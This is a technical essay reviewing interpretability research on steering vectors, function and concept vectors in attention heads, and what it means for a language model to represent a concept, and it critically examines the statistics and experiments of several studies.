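Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, varied the instructions and the questions separately. They wrote definitions of 20 concepts, such as being humorous, moralizing, or bringing every topic back to the sea. For each concept, GPT-5 then wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under both instructions of every pair, which gave 500 differences for each concept at each layer:

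v(p, q) = h(p⁺, q) − h(p⁻, q)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the two instructions in pair p, q is the question and h is the activation. Robertson and colleagues recorded h both at the last token of the prompt and as an average over the model's answer. They used the averages for steering, because these worked better, and the last-token activations to measure how well the differences agree.

Their basic measure, alignment, is the average cosine similarity between two differences. The 500 differences form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Each question has five differences, which form ten pairs, so only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs share a question. If γ is the average similarity of these within-question pairs and λ that of the 123,750 cross-question pairs, the alignment is

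A = 0.008 γ + 0.992 λ

Alignment thus says almost nothing about whether different instructions agree on the same question. To bring this out, Robertson and colleagues define granularity as

G = γ / A

If γ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, A is about 0.5 and G is about 1.2. The instructions agree fairly well on a direction for any one question, but that direction changes from one question to the next. If G is close to 1, sharing a question makes little difference.

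Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each concept, with 50 trials per search. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how coherent it was, and the two ratings were averaged into a score. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, those with higher granularity had lower best scores (a rank correlation of −0.46) and needed more trials to reach 95% of the best score (0.37). Differences between the models don't explain the first result, because the published values also give negative correlations within each model (−0.38, −0.45 and −0.51). Correlations of this size still leave most of the variation unexplained.

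Low granularity is harder to interpret. No within-question pairs share an instruction, but one in five cross-question pairs (24,750) do. If the wording of the instruction strongly affects the direction, these pairs raise λ and can push granularity below 1. Granularity was below 1 for half of the concepts on Gemma 3 27B, with a lowest value of 0.73. If the effects of instruction and question are additive, a value below 1 means that the instruction contributes more than five times as much variance as the question. For these concepts, low granularity suggests that the direction at the end of the prompt depends mainly on the instruction, and it probably doesn't indicate a stable direction.

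The question matters more when activations are averaged over the answers, which makes sense because it largely determines what the model writes about. Robertson and colleagues divided the variation among the 500 differences into a part that depends on the instruction, a part that depends on the question and a remainder, the interaction. On average, the instruction accounted for 0.16 of the variation, the question for 0.42 and the interaction for 0.42. The interaction covers cases in which an instruction works differently for a particular question, but it also includes chance variation in individual answers, because there was only one difference for each combination of instruction and question.

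These shares somewhat understate the importance of the instruction relative to the question. Even if the 500 differences were random, the averages for the 100 questions would account for about 0.20 of the variation by chance, and the averages for the five instructions for less than 0.01. After the standard correction for this, the shares are about 0.19 for the instruction and 0.31 for the question.

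Steering uses the average of all 500 differences. Averaging over 100 questions divides the variance due to the question by 100, but averaging over five instructions divides the variance due to the instruction by only five. If someone replaced all the instructions and questions with new ones of the same kind, about nine tenths of the resulting variance in the steering vector would come from the instructions.

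| Source of variation | Reported share | Corrected share | Share for the finished vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Question | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Interaction, including noise | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The last two columns are rough estimates because each concept had only five instruction pairs. GPT-5 wrote all of the pairs, and instructions from different people would probably vary more.

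Robertson and colleagues conclude that the effect of the instruction is too small to matter. For eight concepts on Gemma 3 27B, they gave more weight to the instructions that behaved most consistently across questions. The new vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and the steering score rose by only 0.1 points. Leaving out the least consistent instruction lowered the score by 0.7 points. But both tests reused the original instructions, so they don't show what vector five different instructions would have produced.

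They also argue that the effect of the question is a property of the concept itself, because concepts with a large question share in one model tended to have one in the others (rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.87). This is suggestive, but the models apparently received the same questions, and a very varied set of questions about humour, for example, would increase its share in every model.

The effects of rewording the instruction and changing the question therefore need different remedies. A researcher can average out the effect of wording by using more instructions, but a study with one template and thousands of questions will mostly give a precise estimate of the vector for that template. If the direction for humour differs between a question about tax and one about dogs, using more questions makes the average more precise, but it may still suit neither question. A long conversation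 changes the context more, and Lampinen and colleagues found that it could even reverse the effect of a steering vector.

A single usable direction often still exists. Among the 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, a tendency to mention books and news articles had the highest granularity, yet its best vector scored 87.6, compared with 89.5 for giving the model the instructions. For a tendency to insert numbers, which had the second-highest granularity, steering scored 87.8 and the instructions scored 83.1. Results were weaker on the other models. On Llama, the best vector for "evil" scored 59.9, a small improvement over the 50 that a model gets by ignoring the concept and writing perfectly coherent text.

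In practice, much of the difficulty is finding a direction that works. Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, which reduced the number of trials needed by about 40% and lowered the final score almost not at all. A vector that fails at one layer and strength may work well at another, so one failure is weak evidence that the model has no direction for the concept.

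### Whether the outputs can identify the vector

A vector that steers well may not be the direction the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that nobody can identify that direction from the model's outputs, because infinitely many other vectors would produce the same outputs.

Their proof uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Let J(x) be the Jacobian at a given layer for input x, and let o be the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Adding a vector v with a small strength α changes the logits approximately linearly:

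o(x, v) ≈ o(x, 0) + α J(x) v

The null space of J(x) consists of all vectors v₀ for which J(x) v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v makes no difference:

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x) v + J(x) v₀ = J(x) v

If the null space contains a nonzero vector, it also contains every multiple of that vector. Adding any of these multiples to v doesn't change its effect, so infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, have the same effect as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with a vector of three numbers and outputs that depend only on the first two, so the third number can be anything.

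The algebra is correct for a single input. But Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if the outputs match for every input, and the Jacobian changes with the input. For example, if a steering vector has three numbers, and the outputs depend only on the first two for one prompt and only on the last two for another, the two null spaces share only the zero vector. Testing both prompts would then identify the steering vector completely. The proof therefore requires a null space that all inputs share, which Venkatesh and Kurapath assume.

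Some evidence suggests that the null space for a single input is large, at least approximately. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) estimates that in Llama 3.1 8B only about seven of the 4,096 directions at the first layer substantially affect the final activation. For the last layer alone, the estimate is about 436. These estimates don't show whether different inputs depend on the same directions. If each input depended on seven new ones, fewer than 600 inputs would cover the whole space. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines a more suitable quantity, the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over many inputs. A direction is in the null space of this average only if it has no effect for any of those inputs.

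A weak effect also differs from no effect. *FishBack* (2026) points out that a direction ignored by a layer's own computation can still reach later layers, because the layer adds its result to the activation instead of replacing it. The paper therefore uses the term "near-null space". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses power laws fitted to the Jacobians of four language models to describe how quickly the effect falls from the strongest direction to weaker ones. A power law declines gradually and never reaches zero.

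Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied noticeably, rather than measuring the null space of the Jacobian directly. They found 57 such directions out of 4,096 at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and 139 out of 2,048 at one layer of Qwen2.5 3B. The directions along which activations varied for these prompts may be quite different from the directions that affect the output. If each prompt contributed one activation, the activations could vary along at most 199 directions, so over 90% of the space would have looked unused in any model of this size. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the unused directions coincide with the null space.

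The linear approximation is a further assumption. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that small changes to an activation often barely affect the output until the activation crosses a boundary, where the output changes sharply. A small change can therefore have no visible effect even in a direction that matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a test that could distinguish such a direction from one the model ignores. The test gradually turns an activation towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and records the angle at which the output begins to respond. If the model ignored the direction, turning the activation slightly further would still have no effect.

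### Checking the experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 pairs of prompts each, and applied them at the middle layer of Llama and Qwen. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to score the models' texts for the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

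The random vectors in this test had length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector had length 10, adding a vector of length 1 would turn it by less than six degrees, so similar scores would be unsurprising. Also, not all of the scores were similar. In a test with 50 random directions per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, and in a comparison across kinds of prompt, two traits reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values near 0.7 to the greater variance of the classifiers' scores for these traits, but for a given difference between averages, more variance makes Cohen's d smaller.

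Another test used random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured the change in the logits directly. For formality in Llama, steering moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding the random vector moved them by a further 64. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the shift from the random vector was between 54% and 105% as large as the shift from steering. A vector in the null space would not have moved the logits. Part of the shift may not affect the probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

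Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison from the same test, in which replacing the steering vector with a random vector moved the logits further than adding a random vector to it. They take this as evidence of equivalence, but replacing the steering vector also removes its effect. If the two effects are at right angles, the distance for formality in Llama should be √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured distance was 137. The result therefore doesn't require a null space.

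Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, give further evidence that components at right angles can matter. For each test prompt, they recorded the activation with and without an instruction to express a concept, and used the difference as the ideal direction for that prompt. They then split an ordinary steering vector into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. When they shrank the second part, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. The second part clearly affected the output, though it may matter more than a random vector would because it comes from real prompts.

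Venkatesh and Kurapath derived two vectors from the same prompts, one by the usual average of differences and the other by taking the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores they produced differed little (Cohen's d = 0.19). The minus sign means little by itself, because a principal component has no natural sign and a researcher has to choose one. But with either sign, two vectors this far apart would not obviously have the same effect.

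The comparison doesn't include the unsteered model's score. Suppose the average sentiment score is 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with one vector and 0.48 with the other, and the standard deviation is 0.21 (these numbers are invented). Cohen's d is then 0.19, and the vectors have opposite effects, as their directions suggest, but the effects are tiny. If the scores with steering were 0.84 and 0.80, Cohen's d would also be 0.19, but both vectors would raise sentiment substantially, which would be remarkable given their directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably changed the traits, but the Cohen's d values they report compare steering vectors only with one another.

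Other work shows that steering can easily leave the text unchanged. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to steer two small models from the answer "London" to the answer "Paris". This worked at a layer selected with a diagnostic test, but steering at the middle layer had no effect on either model. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that steering towards mathematical concepts changed an internal measure of the concept, but a judge saw no difference between the steered and unsteered texts in 95–98% of comparisons. Two quite different vectors would therefore have looked equivalent to that judge.

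### What two different vectors can show

The experiments do not establish that the vectors are equivalent in the strict sense of the proof, but a weaker version of the conclusion does not depend on a null space. A steering vector in Llama has 4,096 numbers, while a formality score is a single number per text. Many vectors could therefore raise the score equally but change the text in different ways, such as making it longer or more hesitant. Successful steering shows that a vector can produce the behaviour, but not that the model uses this direction to represent it. Researchers need other evidence to find out what the model itself uses, such as which components drive its answer without steering. Researchers studying function vectors look for such components.

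We also can't infer that a concept differs between two prompts just because their vectors have a very low cosine similarity, since the vectors may differ only in ways that the model ignores. It would be better to compare the vectors' effects. A researcher can choose strengths at which both vectors clearly change the behaviour relative to the unsteered model, then check whether they change the logits in the same way for each input.

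Braun's results allow a rough version of this check. Vectors from different prompt types often produced shifts in the model's preference that were only weakly correlated across questions, and sometimes negatively correlated. If the differences between the vectors had no effect on the model's behavior, all the vectors would shift its preference by the same amount on any given question, so at least some of the differences do affect it. The model may still have only one concept of impatience, since each vector could contain the same direction for impatience together with different by-products of its prompts, such as the effect of a particular instruction or of having just processed the letter B.

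## Representations that survive a change of format and those that drive the answer

Researchers can study a model's attention heads to find out what the model itself uses. Each layer of a large language model contains dozens of heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head produces its own vector, which the layer adds to the activation, so researchers can record, replace or remove one head's output while leaving the others alone.

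*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to show how models carry out a task they know only from examples. If a prompt lists "hot → cold" and "big → small" and ends with "clean →", a model will usually answer "dirty", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. Todd and colleagues found a small number of heads that carry information about the task. They summed the average outputs of ten such heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and called the result a function vector. They then added this vector to the activation for a prompt with one word and no examples. This raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on questions that GPT-J could answer when it had examples.

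The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt that began "When I think of the word" and then named one, GPT-J continued with an antonym in 0.3% of cases without the vector and in 67.7% with it. Many researchers came to treat function vectors as representations of the underlying concept. Todd and colleagues also tried 20 other templates, but these changed only the labels and punctuation around the examples, so the model still had to answer with a word.

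### Seven relations in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the format more drastically. Their seven concepts are relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present and past tense, and singular and plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, for a total of 1,050. The first format gives five open-ended examples in English, and the second gives five in French or Spanish. The third gives three multiple-choice examples in English, so the answer for the opposite of "spherical" is "(b)" instead of "flat". They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

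They chose heads in two ways. Activation patching finds heads that change the answer. For each head h, they recorded its output at the last token of many intact prompts and took the average, āₕ. They then gave the model a corrupted prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", in which the examples no longer show any relation, so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". Finally they ran the corrupted prompt again, replacing the output of head h with āₕ. If "dirty" becomes more probable, the head has supplied something that the corrupted prompt lacked. The head's score is its average indirect effect:

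AIE(h) = average of [ P(y | p̃, aₕ := āₕ) − P(y | p̃) ]

Here p̃ is a corrupted prompt, y is the correct answer, and aₕ := āₕ means that āₕ replaces aₕ. The average runs first over all prompts within each combination of concept and format, then over the combinations. Most heads score close to zero.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, ignores the answer and examines how a head's outputs are arranged. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They compared these similarities with a second list, in which sᵢⱼ is 1 if prompts i and j show the same concept and 0 if they do not, whatever their formats:

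RSA(h) = ρ( cos(aₕ(pᵢ), aₕ(pⱼ)), sᵢⱼ )

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs. The score is high if a head's outputs are similar for an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt, and less similar for prompts that show different relations.

A function vector is then the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest AIE, and a concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA score. For Llama 3.1 70B, each sum includes the outputs of five heads.

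### How different the two kinds of vector are

The two lists of top five heads shared no heads in any of the four models, and the lists of the top 20 shared at most four. The lists are less distinct further down. Among the top 100, they shared 6 heads in Llama 3.1 70B and 13 in Qwen 2.5 72B, whereas two random lists of 100 would share about two, since each of these models has 5,120 heads. Both kinds of head also occur in similar layers.

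Function vectors mostly grouped by format, while concept vectors mostly grouped by relation. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the difference.

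The right angle is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it seems. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, although most of these pairs presumably represent different relations. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a format part and a relation part at right angles to each other. A similarity of 0.90 between vectors for different relations then means that the format part makes up about 0.9 of the squared length and the relation part about 0.1. If the format parts for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are also at right angles to each other, two antonym vectors from these formats can have a similarity of at most about 0.1, even if their relation parts are identical. Subtracting each format's average vector, much as Wybitul and colleagues subtracted a baseline for their words, would show whether the remaining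 parts are similar.

Opiełka and colleagues looked more closely at three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. The heads' outputs on multiple-choice prompts grouped by relation, but were again nearly at right angles to their outputs on open-ended prompts for the same relation. The researchers infer that the heads have no representation shared across formats that a linear method could find. However, a large format component may be hiding a small shared one here too.

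Their patching experiments suggest that the heads do share something across formats. Inserting the most effective head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct word by 0.23. With outputs from open-ended prompts in another language, the increase was 0.41. The model can therefore use what a head computes for a multiple-choice question to produce a word. Patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect (0.02 at most). In all six combinations, the five most effective heads included function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads.

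### The opposite of "salty"

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues steered the models on ambiguous prompts. Each prompt mixes three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two examples of English-to-French translation, and ends with a new word. Without steering, the models tend to translate that word. The researchers took vectors for the first relation from each of the three formats and measured how much each raised the probability of the intended English word.

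For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most when the researchers added an antonym vector.

| Vector | Source of the vector | Largest gains in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 |
| Function vector | French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5, "fade" +5 |
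| Function vector | Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 |
| Concept vector | English, open-ended | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 |
| Concept vector | French, open-ended | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 |
| Concept vector | Multiple choice | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

The function vector from French prompts promotes *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet", so it contains both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promotes the opening bracket of answers such as "(b)". The concept vectors promote the same English words whichever prompts they come from.

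A researcher who had only the English function vector would probably take it for a pure antonym vector. It also carries the format of its prompts, but the test requires English words, so the researcher wouldn't notice. Only a second format shows which part of the vector belongs to the relation. Even then, the part that carries the format is easy to misread. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of *French* translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests a general signal for answering in a foreign language. Similarly, an image made by inverting a function vector from multiple-choice questions about docks might contain brackets or letters that have nothing to do with docks.

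Across the relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects than concept vectors when they came from English open-ended prompts, the format of the test. The effects of function vectors often shrank or disappeared when the vectors came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less between formats. They also adapted to the language of the prompt. When the ambiguous prompts contained Spanish antonyms and translations from Spanish into English, concept vectors from English prompts promoted the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"), which would not be expected of a vector that represented "English antonym".

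To measure consistency, Opiełka and colleagues compared the model's predictions after steering with the English vector and after steering with a vector from another format. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models. However, vectors with no effect would also give a divergence of zero, because both distributions would equal the unsteered one. Concept vectors generally have weaker effects, which may explain some of their advantage. The "salty" example doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of English vector had similarly large effects there.

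The similarity scores are even less independent. Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads with the highest RSA scores and then showed, apparently on the same prompts, that the sums of those heads' outputs group by relation. The selection itself produced some of that grouping. The steering test is fairer because it uses new prompts and an outcome that played no part in choosing the concept-vector heads. However, they chose the steering strength and the number of heads that gave the largest average effect over all three formats on antonym prompts, so "salty" comes from the one relation they used for tuning.

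A high RSA score doesn't guarantee invariance. About a third of the pairs that share a relation also share a format, so a head could score fairly well by separating relations within each format. Some format information remains in the concept vectors, which had a mean similarity of 0.55 within a format. Some relations may also have no format-stable heads. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found none for "previous" and "next" in Llama 3.1. For these two relations, the similarities reflected familiar lists, such as the weekdays, or whether the prompt used words or letters.

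### Do the format-stable heads affect the answer?

Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they may only strengthen a relation already present in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why concept-vector heads and function-vector heads are separate. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and function-vector heads might then apply it, or concept-vector heads could belong to a backup circuit that usually has no effect.

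Patching one head at a time could miss information that is spread over many heads or exists in several copies. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, therefore removed heads in growing numbers. This follow-up shares authors with the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication. They gave 17 models sequences such as AAABAAA, with words in place of the letters, and asked for the next item. They ranked all heads by causal effect, using a fast approximation to patching, and separately by how well their outputs grouped the patterns across formats (the concept ranking). Removing heads from the top of the causal ranking lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. For the concept ranking, the difference was at most 20.7 points, and removing the top heads did more harm than removing random ones in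 all 17 models.

The heads that encode the pattern therefore seem to contribute to the answer, though less than the causal heads. But the 20.7-point figure comes from removing 19.5% of all heads, which would be about 1,000 in Llama 3.1 70B, so it is weak evidence about the five heads in a concept vector. The random heads also came from all layers, whereas the 150 highest-ranked concept heads in that model were all in layers 22 to 39 of 80, where removing any head might do more damage.

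In another experiment in the same study, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend mainly to the repeated items in a sequence. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads in every trial. In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues had likewise found concept vectors that encoded the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong.

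Other heads are stable across formats and also causally affect the answer. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted each head's output into the words it makes most probable. For antonym tasks, some heads yielded "opposite" or "reverse", which describe the task rather than answer it. On average, 73% of these lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction ("The antonym of push is") or a list of examples. Inserting and amplifying the heads' average outputs in prompts that did not specify the task recovered between 10% and 90% of task performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects.

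This result is compatible with those for concept vectors. Yang and colleagues patched many heads together and multiplied their outputs, so heads with negligible individual effects could have a large combined one. Their criterion for a lexical task head was also lenient, since a head needed only one suitable word among its top ten in at least 10% of prompts. And they compared instructions with examples, not open-ended with multiple-choice questions. But the result shows that invariance and causal effect can occur in the same heads. Wording may also affect answers because two wordings can activate the same representation to different degrees. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the same antonyms differed by up to a factor of four between prompts, and prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate the lexical task heads more strongly.

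Function vectors depend on whether the prompt contains instructions or examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted them from both kinds of prompt for about 50 tasks. The 20 most effective heads for each kind of prompt had only 4 in common in the Llama 3.1 8B models and 7 in the Llama 3.2 3B models. Davidson and colleagues note that their method may have missed a common representation. The lexical task heads are a candidate for one.

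Whether a head drives the answer can also depend on the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) distinguishes "writers", whose removal lowers the score of the correct answer, from "cancellers", whose removal can raise it. The groups kept their opposite effects when the demonstrated rule changed, but one head's effect became small when the task changed to antonyms or capital cities. A high AIE therefore shows that a head matters for the tested tasks, but not that it represents a concept wherever that concept occurs.

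### From word relations to docks

Antonymy relates two words, and its examples all call for the same operation. A dock is a kind of object, and recognizing one involves no such operation. Function vectors may therefore have no close equivalent for docks, and the separation between the two kinds of head may not hold for them. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) studies concepts closer to objects. It patches activations between translation prompts for words such as "cloud" and argues that models represent these concepts independently of language. But a change of language is smaller than a change from text to images.

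Work on vision-language models (VLMs) has mostly studied tasks as well. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) used six tasks, such as naming the capital of a country or the colour of a food. They gave a VLM five examples in words and recorded the whole activation at a token near the end of the prompt, rather than the outputs of selected heads. They then inserted this activation while the model processed an image without any examples. With this method, Idefics2, an open VLM, had an average accuracy of 51%, compared with 18% when the text examples were placed in the prompt and 43% when examples with images were used.

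The vectors from text examples and image examples mostly grouped by task, while the model's representations of the images and words remained distinct. This fits Rajaram and colleagues' finding that a category's name and its pictures were not interchangeable at the image tokens. A VLM may represent the task "name the colour" the same way for words and pictures without having a shared representation of a persimmon. Luo and colleagues used the same question-and-answer layout for both kinds of example, so their result does not show that the vectors would survive a change to multiple choice.

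In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), Fu, Goldberg and colleagues studied function vectors for relations between objects in a picture, such as "above" or "carrying". They used activation patching to choose ten heads for each relation in each of two VLMs. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL was 23.3% accurate with the resulting vectors and 21.3% accurate with four-example prompts. Optimizing the vectors on further examples raised accuracy to 72.2%, but an optimized vector is no longer a record of what the model computed. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the heads are stable across formats. None of the researchers in these studies looked for heads that represent an object the same way across question formats.

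### A proposal: inverting the format-stable heads

An inversion could target such heads directly, but no published study appears to have carried out the following proposal. A researcher would give a VLM the names of many objects in several formats, such as a caption, an open question, a multiple-choice question and a sentence in another language. The researcher would then use representational similarity analysis to select a set S of heads that group the prompts by object. This selection would exclude docks and two of the formats.

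For a query q from one of the unused formats, the target is

v(q) = Σ over h in S of [ aₕ(q, dock) − average of aₕ(q, other objects) ]

The subtraction removes whatever the format adds to every object. The optimization then looks for the image

x∗(q) = argminₓ [ 1 − cos(u(x), v(q)) + R(x) ]

where u(x) is the sum of the same heads' outputs for the image, minus their average for ordinary photographs. The request that accompanies the image has to stay the same in every run. The researcher would repeat the procedure with several random starts, with the heads that have the highest AIE for questions about objects, and with random heads from the same layers.

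Such an experiment would test whether the wording affects a visualization mainly through heads that produce the answer or also through heads that represent the object. If the images from S differed no more between the two unused formats than between random starts, while those from the causal heads differed clearly, the wording would appear to affect how the model answers more than what it represents as a dock. If the images from S also changed with the format, then even the most stable heads would depend on the query.

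A vague representation can easily be invariant, so similar images alone would not be enough. If the heads in S only distinguished waterfronts from other scenes, every wording would produce much the same picture of water and planks, and so would the word "pier". An independent model would therefore have to be able to tell docks from piers using the images. To find out whether the original model depends on these heads, the researcher would also have to remove them and use all the formats to ask it about photographs of docks.

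## What instability implies for the claim that a model has a concept

Suppose such an experiment found that even the most format-stable heads respond differently to docks under each query. Whether this would show that the model has no concept of a dock depends on why the response changes and on how much stability a concept requires, since a strict enough standard would imply that people don't have concepts either.

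### Four readings of a picture that changes

A question about docks might produce a picture of a wooden jetty, while a caption about docks produces one of a container port. If this difference is noise, the wording did not cause it, and more runs would produce both pictures for both queries.

On the single-representation reading, the model has one representation of docks, but each query makes it use a different part of that representation. Similarly, a person who thinks about where to tie up a boat and then about where ships unload may picture two different places while using the same knowledge.

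On the family reading, the model has several representations and uses each in certain contexts, perhaps one for leisure boats and another for shipping. The representations overlap enough for us to call them all "dock".

On the wording reading, nothing in the model corresponds to docks. The model has learned to associate certain strings of words with certain patterns of pixels, and those strings have only the English word "dock" in common.

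| Reading | Random seeds | Crossing test | Probes | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Images differ no more between queries than between seeds | Each query accepts the other's images | A probe from one query works under the other | Vectors from both queries have the same effects |
| Single representation | Images differ more between queries | Each query accepts the other's images unless they lack what it asks about | One probe works under all queries, including new ones | One vector promotes docks under all queries, though not equally |
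| Family | Images differ more between queries | Acceptance is common between similar contexts and rare between dissimilar ones | A probe works in its own context and similar ones | A vector works in its own context and may fail or backfire elsewhere |
| Wording | Images differ more between queries | Acceptance depends on shared words, whatever the image shows | No probe works under wordings with new vocabulary | A vector promotes words or formats from its own prompts |

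Comparing seeds can rule out the noise reading but can't distinguish among the other three. The crossing test, which shows the model one query's image together with another query, can help distinguish them if the images are free of artefacts. Steering is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because many different vectors can have the same effect on the output. In a weaker version of the noise reading, the wording matters but the noise is too large for anyone to see its effect, so the images are no evidence for any of the other readings.

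Whether a model appears to have a single representation of a concept or a family of them depends partly on how complicated a probe is allowed to be. If a model represents docks along one direction in texts about leisure and along another in texts about trade, a linear probe trained on one kind of text may fail on the other. But a more complicated probe could first detect the topic and then check the appropriate direction, which would make the family look like a single representation. Researchers therefore have to decide before running the test how complicated a probe they will allow.

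The family and wording readings also overlap, since a family with a separate member for every wording is just a collection of responses to wordings. They differ in whether meaning predicts how the model will respond to a new wording. A researcher could test this with phrases that match "dock" in meaning or vocabulary but not both. "A place where boats tie up" means roughly the same thing, while "dock his pay" uses the word in a different sense. If a probe for docks responds to the first phrase but not the second, that would be evidence against the wording reading.

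More than one reading can be true of the same model. Opiełka and colleagues found that the outputs of some attention heads grouped mainly by format and those of others by relation, so a model may have a family of representations of a concept in some heads and something closer to a single representation in others.

### What the philosophical standards require

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, all matters of degree, for calling an internal state of a language model a belief. A belief concerns a whole claim, such as "Paris is in France", while a concept is only part of a claim, but the conditions carry over to concepts fairly easily.

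Accuracy requires the beliefs we decode to be mostly true on questions whose answers we know and expect the model to know. For the concept of a dock, the representation would have to pick out real docks. Coherence requires the beliefs to be nearly consistent, including when they are reworded. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that belief.

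Coherence bears most directly on queries, and existing methods have had trouble with it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests, a truth probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements. They attribute the drop to the measurement technique.

Of the four conditions, uniformity comes closest to requiring one stable vector. In its most extreme form, a single direction at a single layer would represent truth for every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between this and having no consistent direction at all. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the representation usable for us, and what satisfies it can change as methods improve. For example, probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers. If a theory predicted the right layer for each sentence,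 researchers could decode all of them by one rule, and the representations would count as highly uniform despite being in different layers. By the same argument, a family of dock representations could be uniform if researchers knew a rule for predicting when the model uses each one. Without such a rule, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the model tracks the truth piecemeal but has no single belief-like representation.

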